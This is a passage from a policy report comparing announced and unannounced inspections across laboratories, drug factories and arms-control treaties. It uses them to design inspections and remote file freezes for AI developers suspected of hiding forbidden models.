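EU law requires some laboratory inspections to be unannounced but lets national authorities decide how many. Article 34 of Directive 2010/63/EU, on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes, says that an "appropriate proportion" of inspections must take place without prior warning. Each year, authorities must inspect at least a third of the establishments that use animals, choosing them by risk, and every establishment that breeds, supplies or uses primates. The directive gives no percentage for unannounced inspections, so a country could argue that its share was appropriate whether it made unannounced visits to one laboratory in seven, as ASRU does, or to half of them.

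In the United States, by contrast, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) does not announce its routine inspections. The Animal Welfare Act requires it to inspect each research facility at least once a year. The Act does not cover rats and mice bred for research, which made up almost all of the animals involved in ASRU's 2024 cases.

The American dispute has mainly been about how much of a laboratory inspectors examine. In May 2021 the journalist David Grimm reported in *Science* that a 2019 internal USDA policy allowed "focused" visits to laboratories accredited by AAALAC International, a private body that assesses animal care. On these visits, inspectors could examine only part of the facility, its animals or its paperwork. The policy treated accreditation as a sign of low risk, which would let inspectors spend more time elsewhere. Critics objected that the law requires the government to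 inspect every facility, and that AAALAC visits only about every three years, on dates arranged with the laboratory. If USDA inspectors saw only part of a laboratory on their surprise visits, some rooms would never be inspected without notice.

Evidence that accreditation lowers risk is also disputed. Goodman, Chandna and Borch (2015), in *Does Accreditation by AAALAC Ensure Greater Compliance With Animal Welfare Laws?*, compared USDA inspection records and found that accredited facilities had more violations on average than others, even after allowing for the number of animals. Goodman and Chandna worked for an animal-rights organisation, and accredited laboratories may do more complicated work with more ways to break a rule. Still, the result weakens the case for giving those laboratories lighter inspections. An AI regulator would face the same choice if developers offered private auditors'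 certificates in exchange for fewer or narrower visits.

### The case for notice, and what an insider saw

Regulators have practical reasons to announce a visit. An audit of a laboratory's systems depends on interviewing the people who run them, and the vet or the licence holder may be away during a surprise visit. Some animal units keep their animals free of particular infections, and a visitor who was in another unit the day before could bring one in. With notice, the site can arrange clean clothing and a safe route, and find the records that inspectors want. Jones also says in the answers that the quality, depth and scope of audits matter as well as their number.

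These are good reasons for some notice, but not for weeks of it. An inspector who needs to stay away from other animals before a visit can do so without telling the laboratory. If the licence holder is away, inspectors can look at the cages that day and arrange the interview for later. The HFEA has shown that paperwork can precede the visit without revealing its date. The critics' argument is strongest for daily care, where staff can fix problems in an afternoon and let them return once the inspectors have gone.

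Even a surprise visit misses conduct that stops when a stranger walks in. In 1997 Channel 4 broadcast *It's a Dog's Life*, a documentary with footage that the investigator Zoe Broughton had filmed secretly while working at Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British contract laboratory. It showed technicians hitting and shaking beagles, which they did in front of Broughton because they took her for a colleague. Two of the technicians later admitted cruelty charges. The laboratory held Home Office licences and was subject to inspection, but it was the film that exposed the abuse. Arriving unannounced would have given an inspector a better chance of seeing a neglected cage, but probably not of seeing a technician hit a dog.

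Regulators usually cannot work undercover, but they can make it easier for staff to talk. HFEA inspectors leave leaflets in clinics explaining how to raise a concern. In 2025–26 the HFEA investigated 13 clinical whistleblowing allegations, though some were outside its remit. An inspection can therefore produce evidence after the inspectors have left. Similarly, an engineer at an AI developer who would not speak up in front of a manager might write to the regulator a week later.

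### What carries over to an AI developer

Much of what these inspectors examine would still be there after an hour's warning. In one of ASRU's 2024 cases, a boiler fault affected 13,952 mice and 1,625 rats at a single facility. Nobody could remove that many animals in an hour, and the cages, ventilation and drains would remain even if someone did. An AI developer's chips and buildings would also be hard to remove, but a full trillion-parameter checkpoint can be sent away over a fast connection in 19 minutes. The two weeks' notice that the HFEA gives small clinics as a concession is more than a thousand times as long.

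Like a model checkpoint, a frozen embryo is easy to destroy. Clinic staff can do it in a minute, but it is hard to conceal because other people know about the embryo. The patients expect it to be in storage and may have their own copies of the consent forms. The HFEA also expects clinics to report every movement of eggs, sperm and embryos through its data system, so a record exists outside the clinic before any inspector arrives. An AI developer, however, can create and delete a checkpoint without anyone outside the company knowing it existed.

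Embryo research is closer to the AI case. UK law forbids keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A researcher who broke that rule could discard the embryo on the fifteenth day, or when inspectors arrived. Inspectors would then have to rely on the log of when the embryo was created and when its development ended. If the researcher can change those dates, the log has the same weakness as a training log. Inspectors could check it against purchase records, incubator data and colleagues' memories, but they could not recover the embryo.

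An AI regulator would need to change the HFEA's timetable before copying it. A clinic that learns in January what inspectors will read in April can improve its paperwork, but it still has to account for its patients' embryos. A developer with the same 12 weeks could delete an undeclared model and alter its logs to match the documents it sent. Inspectors who arrived unannounced in April would then only be comparing those documents with the altered logs. Asking for documents first would help only if the developer could no longer change the underlying files without leaving a trace. Even if the developer could do so, an unannounced visit would show its ordinary practice, as it does a clinic's.

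Self-reporting might be harder to transfer to AI developers. A rule that made them notify the regulator when a model showed a marker of sentience would resemble the duty of ASRU's licence holders to report excess suffering. But a laboratory that reports a breach usually risks little. Most breaches were accidents, and in 75% of the 2024 cases the only consequence was advice from an inspector. A developer that reported a sentient model under a ban could lose the model and the money spent on training it. Laboratory staff can also see that a mouse has no food, while a developer's staff may honestly disagree about whether they have seen a marker. If developers reported less than laboratories do, the regulator would have to find more of the breaches itself, and the British figures give little reason to think that one announced audit every two years would find them.

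## What studies find when notice is removed

The British figures cannot isolate the effect of notice. A fair test would use the same inspectors and checklist at similar sites and vary only the warning. Few researchers have tried this. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben searched the scientific literature for their 2013 paper, *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, and found only three relevant articles. Nobody appears to have published a comparison for AI developers, so the evidence has to come from hospitals, nursing homes and drug factories.

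### Hospitals and nursing homes

The most rigorous comparison took place in Denmark between August 2014 and March 2015. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 of the country's 30 public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting between inspectors and managers, so all 23 expected to be inspected in the two days before it. Inspectors came on those days at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12. At each hospital, a doctor and a nurse spent two days checking 113 indicators of organisation, patient care and safety.

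Hospitals given no notice passed 96.0% of 8,519 checks, and those given notice passed 96.5% of 7,683. After adjusting for differences between the indicators, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. They also found no significant difference on the safety standards that matter most for accreditation, such as identifying patients correctly.

Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in failure rates, and the result rules out one that large. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.5 points more failures without notice to 1.3 points fewer. Hospitals with notice failed only 3.5% of their checks, so surprise could have raised the failure rate to 6%. The trial is good evidence that Danish hospitals were not hiding widespread failings, but weaker evidence that notice makes no difference.

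The trial also gave managers who expected inspectors little reason to prepare, because the results would stay private and could not affect a hospital's accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some managers may have deliberately done nothing, though they could not confirm this. An AI developer that could lose its licence would have much more reason to use the notice.

The hospital inspectors reported no trouble finding the records or staff they needed, even when they came unannounced. This weakens the argument that a regulator has to announce a visit to meet the right people. The finding may carry over to AI companies better than the others do, although their engineers may be working from home, whereas a hospital always has staff on duty.

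By contrast, an earlier Australian pilot that Ehlers and colleagues describe suggested that more health organisations would fail accreditation under short-notice inspections than had failed at their previous inspection. But this comparison can't separate the effect of notice from the effects of anything else that changed between the two inspections.

In the Netherlands, inspectors visited the same nursing homes twice, first unannounced and later announced. Klerks and colleagues concluded that inspectors did not find more risks, or different ones, on the unannounced visits, but did get a better picture of the care residents received. Announced visits were better for assessing the organisation and whether it had the conditions for good care. The order of the visits complicates the comparison, because homes could correct problems after the first visit, leaving fewer to find at the second, but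 inspectors could also learn from the first visit where to look.

The Dutch result is plausible, because an organisation's staffing and management change slowly and inspectors need managers to explain them. An AI developer's review procedures are probably similar, so announcing a visit to examine them would do little harm. Engineers' day-to-day compliance with those procedures is more like daily care in a nursing home, where unannounced visits gave a better picture. Klerks and colleagues also found evidence that unannounced visits were less of a burden on the homes, presumably because staff did not spend weeks preparing.

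### Behaviour while inspectors are present

Even without notice, people may behave differently once inspectors arrive. Evidence comes from American hospitals, which the Joint Commission, an accrediting body, inspects without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Under Scrutiny*, by Jake Miller, describes how Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and a colleague studied patients at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. They used records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for older people, to compare patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

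Patients who arrived at a hospital during an inspection were 1.5% less likely to die within 30 days, or roughly one fewer death per 1,000 patients. At major teaching hospitals, the risk fell by nearly 6%. The improvement disappeared soon after the inspectors left.

The researchers did not compare announced with unannounced visits, so their result does not show what difference notice would have made. They suspect that staff became more vigilant because they were being watched, but could not confirm this. Infection rates and most of the other safety measures they examined did not change.

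If engineers react in the same way, inspectors at an AI developer would see unusually careful work from their first hour. A researcher might report an odd model response that she would have ignored the week before. To know what is normal, inspectors would need records from earlier weeks. Barnett and Jena could study those weeks because Medicare held data on the patients. An AI regulator could make the same comparison if a cloud company or another outsider held usage records. It could check, for example, whether a developer ran far more welfare tests during the inspection than in the month before.

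### Forged records in Indian drug factories

Drug factories are a closer match for an AI developer that has something to hide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects factories around the world that make medicines for the American market. It almost always inspects US factories unannounced but has usually given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between January 2014 and August 2015, the FDA cut the notice in India to one business day or less.

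The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) reports that the rate of inspections ending in "official action indicated", the FDA's most serious rating, rose by almost 60%. The FDA gives that rating when it finds problems serious enough to justify regulatory action.

It is hard to know how much of the increase came from the shorter notice, because the programme covered all inspections in India and left no factories there on the old notice for comparison. The FDA also stopped having companies arrange inspectors' travel. Companies had taken inspectors on golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal, and inspectors may have become stricter once they no longer relied on their hosts. They may also have looked harder for fraud, because Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, had pleaded guilty to falsifying quality data the year before.

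The FDA did not treat the result as conclusive. It told GAO that it ended the programme partly because it lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria. Eban says the FDA gave no explanation at the time, and notes that it was under political pressure to approve more cheap medicines.

FDA inspectors were due at a Ranbaxy factory on a Monday in January 2014, but an FDA official feared that the date had leaked and sent them on Sunday instead. In the quality-control laboratory, they found dozens of workers backdating training, cleaning and test records, and a notebook listing the documents to forge. If they had come on Monday, they might have found a complete set of records. The FDA sent the company a warning letter and blocked the factory's drugs. Another factory had perfectly ordered records of sterility tests for samples that did not exist.

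The Ranbaxy workers were caught because forging consistent paper records took longer than the warning they got. One FDA investigator said of such factories, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." An AI developer would also have to make many records agree, but it could automate much of the work, perhaps even by having its own models write the false experiment notes. If that cut a weekend of forgery to an hour, inspectors would be less likely to arrive while it was happening.

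The Indian programme also shows how hard it is to keep a visit secret. According to Eban, staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking information, hotels passed on inspectors' itineraries, and executives from different companies shared news in a WhatsApp group. The FDA started booking travel through the US embassy to bypass its India office. An AI regulator would have to be at least as careful, since one leaked message would give a developer time to destroy an encryption key.

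Inspectors can sometimes catch the destruction of evidence even when the site expects them. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical product regulation, reports that security cameras at a site of the drug company Hetero recorded people shredding documents in the middle of the night, hours before an FDA inspection. Such footage shows that someone destroyed papers but not what was in them. Similarly, an access record would show that someone deleted a checkpoint but not what it contained.

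### The FDA's second pilot

In March 2022 the FDA began a more carefully designed pilot in India and China. According to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024), it compares inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead with "unannounced" ones, which the FDA defines as giving 72 hours' notice or less. The second group therefore includes both short-notice inspections and some that give less than an hour's warning. That difference may not matter much for physical problems such as flies in a factory's laboratory. But in 72 hours a developer with a 100-gigabit connection could send more than 200 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model off-site, so a good result from the pilot would not show that 72 hours is short enough for AI.

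By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 inspections under the pilot, 110 of them unannounced. It plans to complete about 250 announced and 250 unannounced inspections, which may still be too few for a clear answer. In fiscal year 2019, 13% of all FDA drug inspections received the most serious rating. If announced inspections in the pilot receive that rating at the same rate, and removing notice raises the rate by 60%, to about 21%, a pilot of that size would have only about a two-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant difference.

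An internal evaluation of the first phase in India, which the FDA finished in April 2023, found that inspectors had twice arrived to find another country's regulator already on site. Two inspections could not go ahead as planned, one because the company had gone out of business and the other because the factory said it was not ready. In both cases the inspectors went to a different factory the next day. Staffing was a larger problem, because the FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, whereas most of its inspectors used to go alone. GAO found that the agency was already short of investigators.

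The FDA was still evaluating interim results in January 2025, according to the trade publication Pharma Manufacturing, but that May it decided to expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories. It called the existing system a double standard, because foreign companies often had weeks to prepare and American ones did not. Despite this notice, it said, inspectors found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad. Announced inspections can evidently find a lot, but the comparison does not show how much more the FDA would find without notice, because foreign and American factories may differ in other ways.

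The FDA has since made the change quickly. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* (August 2026), by FDA officials Miller and Zeta, gives these figures for the agency's offices in India and China. The numbers of unannounced inspections are calculated from the percentages it reports.

| Office | Fiscal year | All inspections | Share unannounced | Number unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2025 | 139 | 47% | About 65 |
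| India | 2026, part-year | 76 | 87% | About 66 |
| China | 2025 | 192 | 19% | About 36 |
| China | 2026, part-year | 114 | 61% | About 70 |

In India, the share rose mainly because the office made far fewer announced inspections. Miller and Zeta say unannounced inspections assess true manufacturing quality more effectively, but they do not compare what inspectors found with and without notice. More than four years after the pilot began, the 60% increase from the earlier programme is still the main published number on what the FDA gains from surprise inspections.

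### Why the results differ

The Danish and Indian results conflict less than they appear to. A 60% increase in the Danish failure rate would take it from 3.5% to 5.6%, which is within the trial's margin of error. The two figures also measure different things, since a hospital can fail a few checks without warranting action against it.

The Indian factories also had more reason to cheat, because they could lose access to the American market, while the Danish hospitals in the trial risked nothing. The hospital inspectors mostly checked whether staff followed established procedures, which are hard to introduce in a few weeks, whereas much of the fraud in India involved records that workers could write the day before an inspection. A developer hiding a forbidden model would resemble the factories in both respects, and could change its records even faster. A developer with merely a poor testing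 routine might be more like the hospitals.

A large effect at a few sites can also be hard to see in an average. Suppose that 5% of AI developers were concealing a forbidden project, and that announced inspections would expose a fifth of them while unannounced inspections would expose four-fifths. Surprise would then make inspectors four times as likely to catch a developer with a concealed project. Across all developers, though, the share of inspections that found a project would rise only from 1% to 4%. A trial the size of the Danish one would probably include just one developer with a concealed project, so it could easily find no difference.

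An AI regulator would struggle to run a large enough trial itself. At 68 inspections a year, the number ASRU made in 2024, it would need more than seven years to match the 500 that the FDA plans. It would therefore have to choose its notice periods before it had that evidence. The evidence from factories is a better guide than the evidence from hospitals to what a dishonest developer would do with advance notice.

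## How arms-control treaties limit what can be moved after notice

Governments rarely let foreign inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base, because the inspectors need permission to land and an escort, and the host wants time to shield secrets unrelated to the inspection. Negotiators have instead tried to make notice less useful to a host that cheats. Under the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, the host had to stop moving weapons soon after it learned which base the inspectors would visit. At a site suspected of making chemical weapons, the host has to record the vehicles that leave. At uranium enrichment plants, inspectors wait so briefly for access that the operator should not have time to undo a forbidden change.

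### New START: a freeze within an hour

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, carrying at most 1,550 warheads. They exchanged data on their weapons, and each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, including up to ten visits to bases with deployed weapons. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, gives the timetable for these ten visits.

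If a US team gave Russia the minimum 32 hours' notice at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the team would land at 5 p.m. on Tuesday and have until 9 p.m. to name the base. Russia would have to impose pre-inspection restrictions there by 10 p.m. and deliver the inspectors by 9 p.m. on Wednesday. Russia would know for up to 36 hours that an inspection was coming before it learned which base, and would then have at most an hour to impose the restrictions.

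Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host could not take missiles, bombers or mobile launchers off the site during the freeze, nor any closed vehicle or covered object big enough to hide one. The host also could not open closed silo doors, start taking missiles out of their launchers, or start adding or removing warheads. Submarines had to stay in the waters around their base. The host could break these rules only to deal with an emergency, such as a fault in a missile. Once the inspectors had chosen what to examine, the freeze ended for everything else.

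These rules suit large missiles because guards need to stop only large vehicles. Taking a missile out of a silo also requires heavy equipment and work in the open, which satellites may photograph, and a host could do little of that work in an hour. But the host enforced the freeze on itself for up to 23 hours before inspectors arrived. If it had driven an undeclared missile away during that time, the base would have matched its declaration. The main deterrent was the risk that a satellite would photograph the missile on the road or that someone at the base would reveal the move.

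The negotiators also anticipated that a base might be nearly empty. When the inspectors named a base, the host had to tell them how many deployed weapons were there. If fewer than half of the base's land-based missiles were present, for example, the inspectors could choose another base or go home without using up one of their visits.

Keeping the target secret until the team landed also protected the evidence, because rearranging every base the team might choose would have been slow and conspicuous. This would help less with an AI developer, which might keep all its checkpoints in one storage system and so have only one place to clear.

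The treaty is no longer in force. Both countries paused inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START* (2023). Russia also stopped supplying data in 2023. Earlier inspections and data exchanges had not publicly revealed any violation. That record is equally consistent with a freeze on movement that deterred cheating and with two countries that had little wish to cheat.

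New START expired on 5 February 2026. At the time, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep the limits, but the United States said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September. Neither country could force the other to admit inspectors. A national AI regulator would have more power over a developer, because it could withdraw the developer's licence or go to court.

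### Recording exits at a suspected chemical site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that suspects another of breaking the ban on chemical weapons can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out, and they can go to any site, declared or not. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the timetable.

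The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. If it got the minimum notice at 9 a.m. Monday, the team would land at 9 p.m. By 9 a.m. Tuesday, the host would have to start recording every vehicle leaving the site, using traffic logs, photographs or video. It would have to bring the team to the edge of the site by 9 a.m. Wednesday, but could keep them outside until 9 a.m. Saturday, 108 hours after landing.

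Much of the delay is time for the two sides to negotiate the perimeter, up to 24 hours at the airport and another 72 at the site. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must include the whole requested area. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, points out that a host might propose a much larger one to give inspectors more places to search. At most types of declared site the perimeter is already settled, and inspectors should be inside within about 27 hours of landing.

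Unlike New START, these rules do not stop the host from moving items out. The host does not have to record what leaves during the first 24 hours after it learns the location. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can monitor the exits and search departing vehicles, subject to limits that protect secrets, but they cannot search people or private cars. That exemption does little harm when inspectors are looking for production equipment or a stock of shells. But one large hard drive can hold a full 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, and an employee could carry the drive out in a bag.

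Whether five days' notice matters depends partly on the chemical. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack. Chlorine, however, disperses quickly and leaves very little evidence, and an AI developer can delete a model checkpoint even faster.

No country appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. Greengarden described the procedure as uncharted territory in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. The OPCW reports regularly on whether it could carry out such an inspection, as in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). It has also held exercises, but these cannot show how a government with something to hide would use the 108 hours. The timetable is therefore better evidence of what governments would accept than of what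 would detect cheating.

One reason for the lack of requests may be that a challenge inspection is an open accusation. Greengarden quotes a warning from Laura Holgate, a former US official, about a related kind of OPCW investigation in Syria. Holgate said that if inspectors found nothing, Syria's ally Russia could use the result to discredit the organisation. An AI regulator could face similar criticism if it used for-cause inspections only in exceptional cases. If it inspected often, a visit that found nothing would attract less attention.

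A different OPCW inspection in Syria shows the problem with giving notice. In November 2016 the OPCW's governing council ordered inspections of the Barzah research centre near Damascus. On 19 January 2017 the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would come in ten days, but Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds. The inspectors got in on 25 February, more than five weeks after the notice, and did not see every area. Neither that inspection nor one in November 2017 found any chemicals listed in the convention.

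In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Barzah, which they considered part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. Greengarden suggests that the delay might have given Syria time to remove cylinders of chlorine, which the convention does not list. There is no proof that it did, and the clean samples cannot settle the question. They would have been stronger evidence of innocence if movement had been frozen from 19 January and somebody had checked that Syria complied.

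### Managed access when the computer is the evidence

During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host has a right to managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Convention's examples include removing sensitive papers from offices, covering equipment, logging off computers and turning off devices that display data. The host must still make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered does not breach the Convention, and it may not use these rights to hide a violation.

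A chemical inspector can still gather evidence when a site's computer screens are blank, because the tanks and pipes are still there and a laboratory can analyse a wipe from a valve. With the screens blank, an inspector of an AI developer would see only racks of servers, and the developer could truthfully say that its training logs and code contain valuable secrets. The right to remove papers would be an even bigger problem, because if staff could clear out confidential files before the inspectors arrived, nobody could later tell whether they had also removed evidence.

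The solution is to preserve the files first and negotiate afterwards about who may read them. New START inspectors followed a similar principle when they counted the warheads on a missile. The host could prepare the missile's front section out of sight, but the inspectors could watch or seal the exits while it did so. The host could also cover the warheads, hiding their design but not their number. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five metres away.

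Some of the chemical rules could also work for AI. A host may limit the analysis of a sample to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products. Similarly, a program could search a locked checkpoint for one specified marker of sentience and report only whether it was present, so inspectors would never see the weights. This would require a marker that specialists could detect reliably.

A host may also ask inspectors to enter only a percentage of its buildings, which the inspectors choose. An AI regulator could let its inspectors choose 10% of a developer's checkpoints to examine, but if only one of 200 were forbidden, they would miss it nine times out of ten.

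### Two hours to enter a centrifuge hall

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar conflict between secrecy and speed at centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium for power stations. An operator could also use the centrifuges to make highly enriched uranium for a bomb, for example by changing the pipes that connect them. Inspectors can look for such changes inside the centrifuge halls. But operators wanted to keep inspectors out, because centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and could help another country build a bomb.

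Between 1980 and 1983, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked out a compromise under which inspectors could ask to enter the enrichment halls without notice a limited number of times a year, and the operator would let them in within two hours. The project's members were Australia, Japan, the United States, the three countries behind the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), the IAEA, and Euratom, the European nuclear agency.

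During those two hours, the operator can cover sensitive parts and arrange an escort. This wait must be shorter than the time an operator would need to remove the altered pipes, restore the original layout and clean up. In the terms used for AI developers, there is no formal notice and inspectors wait up to two hours at the door, so the warning time is still shorter than the concealment time.

The two-hour limit does not work against every kind of cheating. An operator could make highly enriched uranium without changing the pipes, by feeding enriched uranium back through the same machines. The halls might still look normal, so inspectors also need to take measurements and samples, which can pick up particle traces.

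The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that countries can adopt on top of their ordinary inspections, also has a two-hour rule. The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under the protocol. But inspectors already at a nuclear site for certain other inspections can ask to see any other place on it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The protocol does not forbid the host to move things during the notice period. It also allows managed access, which lets the host limit what inspectors see, including to protect commercial secrets.

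At an AI developer, a two-hour limit would be short enough to protect the chips but not the checkpoints.

| Inspection | When the host learns the location | Limit on movement | When inspectors get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, deployed weapons | Up to 4 hours after inspectors land | Ban on moving weapons, within 1 hour of the naming | Within 24 hours of the naming |
| Chemical challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before inspectors land | Record of vehicle exits, from 12 hours after landing at the latest | Within 108 hours of landing |
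| Centrifuge halls | When inspectors ask to enter | None | Within 2 hours |
| Additional Protocol, ordinary notice | At least 24 hours before access | None | When the notice ends |
| Additional Protocol, inspectors already on site | Usually at least 2 hours before access | None | When the notice ends |

### Freezing an AI developer's files

A freeze like New START's would be too slow for an AI developer, because the treaty allows an hour to impose it and the developer could transfer or delete a checkpoint in that time. The freeze would have to begin automatically, before anyone at the company learned of the inspection. No regulator operates such a system for AI developers, so any design for one relies on analogy.

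The regulator could send the developer's systems a digitally signed command that would prevent files from being deleted or overwritten, prevent encryption keys from being destroyed, and block large outgoing network transfers. The staff would be told that inspectors were coming only after this freeze took effect. For the files it covered, the freeze would cut the warning time almost to zero, even if the inspectors arrived a week later.

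The ban on deletion would be the most important part. Driving a missile away removes the evidence from the base, but copying a checkpoint to another country leaves the original in place. Inspectors could still examine the original as long as nobody could delete it or destroy its encryption key. The main reason to block outgoing transfers is to stop the developer from continuing the forbidden work elsewhere.

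Blocking transfers would also be harder than stopping large trucks at a gate. A developer could split a checkpoint into thousands of small files, so the limit would have to apply to the total volume. But a popular chatbot already sends out a lot of data. If a million people each received 200 bytes of text a second, it would send 200 megabytes a second, enough to move the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model in under three hours. A better rule might let the machines that serve customers keep running but cut the checkpoint storage off from the internet. A regulator that wanted to interfere less could record large transfers instead, as chemical inspectors record vehicles.

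### Who would hold the switch

In the simplest arrangement, the regulator would call a compliance officer at the company, who would start the freeze. This resembles New START, under which the host country imposed the restrictions itself. It would work with an honest developer, but a dishonest officer could warn a colleague before starting the freeze, and satellites could not detect the deletion of files.

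If the regulator held the switch, it could act without warning anyone. But an attacker who stole the regulator's credentials could freeze every licensed developer at once, and a government could threaten a freeze to pressure a company. The command should therefore only preserve files, not give anyone access to them. The system could also require approval from a second body, such as a court, and end the freeze automatically after a few days unless that body extended it.

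If a developer rents its computers, the cloud company could be responsible for preserving the files. It controls the physical drives, so it could keep the files even if the developer's administrators tried to delete them. It might be reluctant to act against a large customer, but it would have less to hide than the developer.

Freezing storage is harder when a developer has its own data centre, because its engineers could disconnect the system that receives the command. The regulator could require the storage to freeze automatically whenever it lost contact. But an ordinary network fault would also trigger the freeze, so the rule would probably need a delay of a few minutes, during which a dishonest engineer could destroy an encryption key.

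### Proving that the freeze worked

New START inspectors compared what they found with the data that applied when the restrictions began. An AI regulator would need a similar baseline. When the freeze began, the storage system could send the regulator the hash and size of every frozen file. Inspectors who arrived three days later could recompute the hashes and see whether any file had changed or gone missing. The hashes would reveal almost nothing about the files' contents.

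A list of checkpoint hashes would expose substitutions more reliably than the missile identifiers used under New START, because a substituted checkpoint would not match the hash on the list. Under New START, each country put its own permanent identifier on each missile, and inspectors read it during a visit. A dishonest host could in principle have put the right label on the wrong missile.

The list would be of little use if the developer had rigged the software that produced it. The software could leave out one storage system or report that it had blocked a deletion when it had not. To detect this, inspectors could compare the total size of the listed files with the number of drives in the building, and they could order the deletion of a harmless test file and check that it survived.

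The regulator could also hold drills, in which it triggered the freeze and checked the results remotely. If it held drills every month but visited only once a year, the staff would learn little from a freeze about whether inspectors were coming. Drills would not reveal a data centre that the developer had never declared.

### The cost to running services

AI companies routinely delete files. A training run may replace its old checkpoints every few hours, and users may ask a company to erase their conversations. A run that saved a 14-terabyte checkpoint every hour and could delete none of them would fill about 1,000 terabytes in three days. Storing them for a month would cost about $20,000, at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month.

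A freeze would cost much more if the storage filled up and training stopped. At an assumed $2 an hour for each chip, a cluster of 12,288 chips would cost about $590,000 per idle day. A regulator could therefore require developers to keep enough spare storage for a freeze of a stated length. Many storage systems can already take snapshots, which keep the old version of each file while programs keep changing the current one, so the service could run almost normally during a freeze.

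The limits on New START's freeze suggest other ways to reduce the burden of an AI freeze. New START's freeze covered only certain items, and most of it ended once inspectors had chosen what to examine. An AI freeze could exclude customers' conversations unless inspectors had a reason to want them, and could end for all other files once inspectors had selected the checkpoints and logs they needed.

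An emergency exception would also be necessary. If a thief stole an encryption key, the developer would have to re-encrypt its files with a new one. Requiring it to deposit the old key with a third party first would let it do so without destroying evidence.

A freeze under a rule on sentience should not force the developer to keep running a system that might be suffering. The developer could preserve the evidence by saving a checkpoint and then stopping the program. Without that save, anything the program had learned since its last checkpoint would be lost, because it would exist only in the chips' memory.

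Even a perfect freeze would not stop managers from coaching witnesses or improving daily practices before a visit. They could also wipe any device the freeze did not cover. If a forbidden program was small enough to run on a laptop, its owner could take the laptop off site and erase the program.

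## Entering the premises and securing data on arrival

No AI regulator can freeze a developer's files remotely, so inspectors would have to secure the evidence after they arrived. The European Commission's competition inspectors have the most developed published practice for securing digital records. They make for-cause, usually unannounced visits to look for evidence that companies have fixed prices or shared out markets, and much of that evidence is on computers and phones.

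### Steps of a Commission inspection

An inspection begins with a formal decision that states its subject and purpose. EU courts require the European Commission to have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the date of the decision, so it may not inspect a company merely in the hope of finding something.

Under the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024), inspectors hand over a certified copy of the inspection decision but do not have to justify it. The company may call its lawyers, but inspectors can enter and occupy offices before the lawyers arrive. They wait only briefly for the lawyers before examining records, sealing rooms or questioning staff. At an AI developer, even that delay could be too long, because destroying an encryption key takes a fraction of a second. The note does not list blocking user accounts among the steps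 that may wait for a lawyer, so inspectors could perhaps ask for that first.

Once the company receives the decision, it must preserve its evidence and tell its staff to do the same. Unfortunately, dishonest employees will also learn from this instruction that inspectors are in the building.

Inspectors can require the company's IT staff to block individual accounts, disconnect running computers from the network and turn on built-in functions that prevent deletion. They can also require log files showing how the staff carried out these requests. The logs give inspectors some check on the administrators, who know the systems better than the inspectors do and might only pretend to block an account.

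Inspectors may search servers, laptops, phones, backup tapes and cloud services. They may also search an employee's own phone if the employee uses it for work and has it on the premises. The power to search cloud services would be essential at an AI developer, whose checkpoints may be stored far from its offices. Inspectors use forensic software to make an exact copy of the data, including any deleted data it can recover, and then search the copy. They can keep the original device until the visit ends, but they have no power to seize original documents, according to the OECD.

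When inspectors leave for the night, they can seal a room or a set of records, and the company must make sure nobody breaks the seal. At the end of the inspection, they give the company a copy of everything they selected for the case file. The sample data set on the European Commission's *Inspections* page comes with a hash, which would let either side show that the other had altered its copy.

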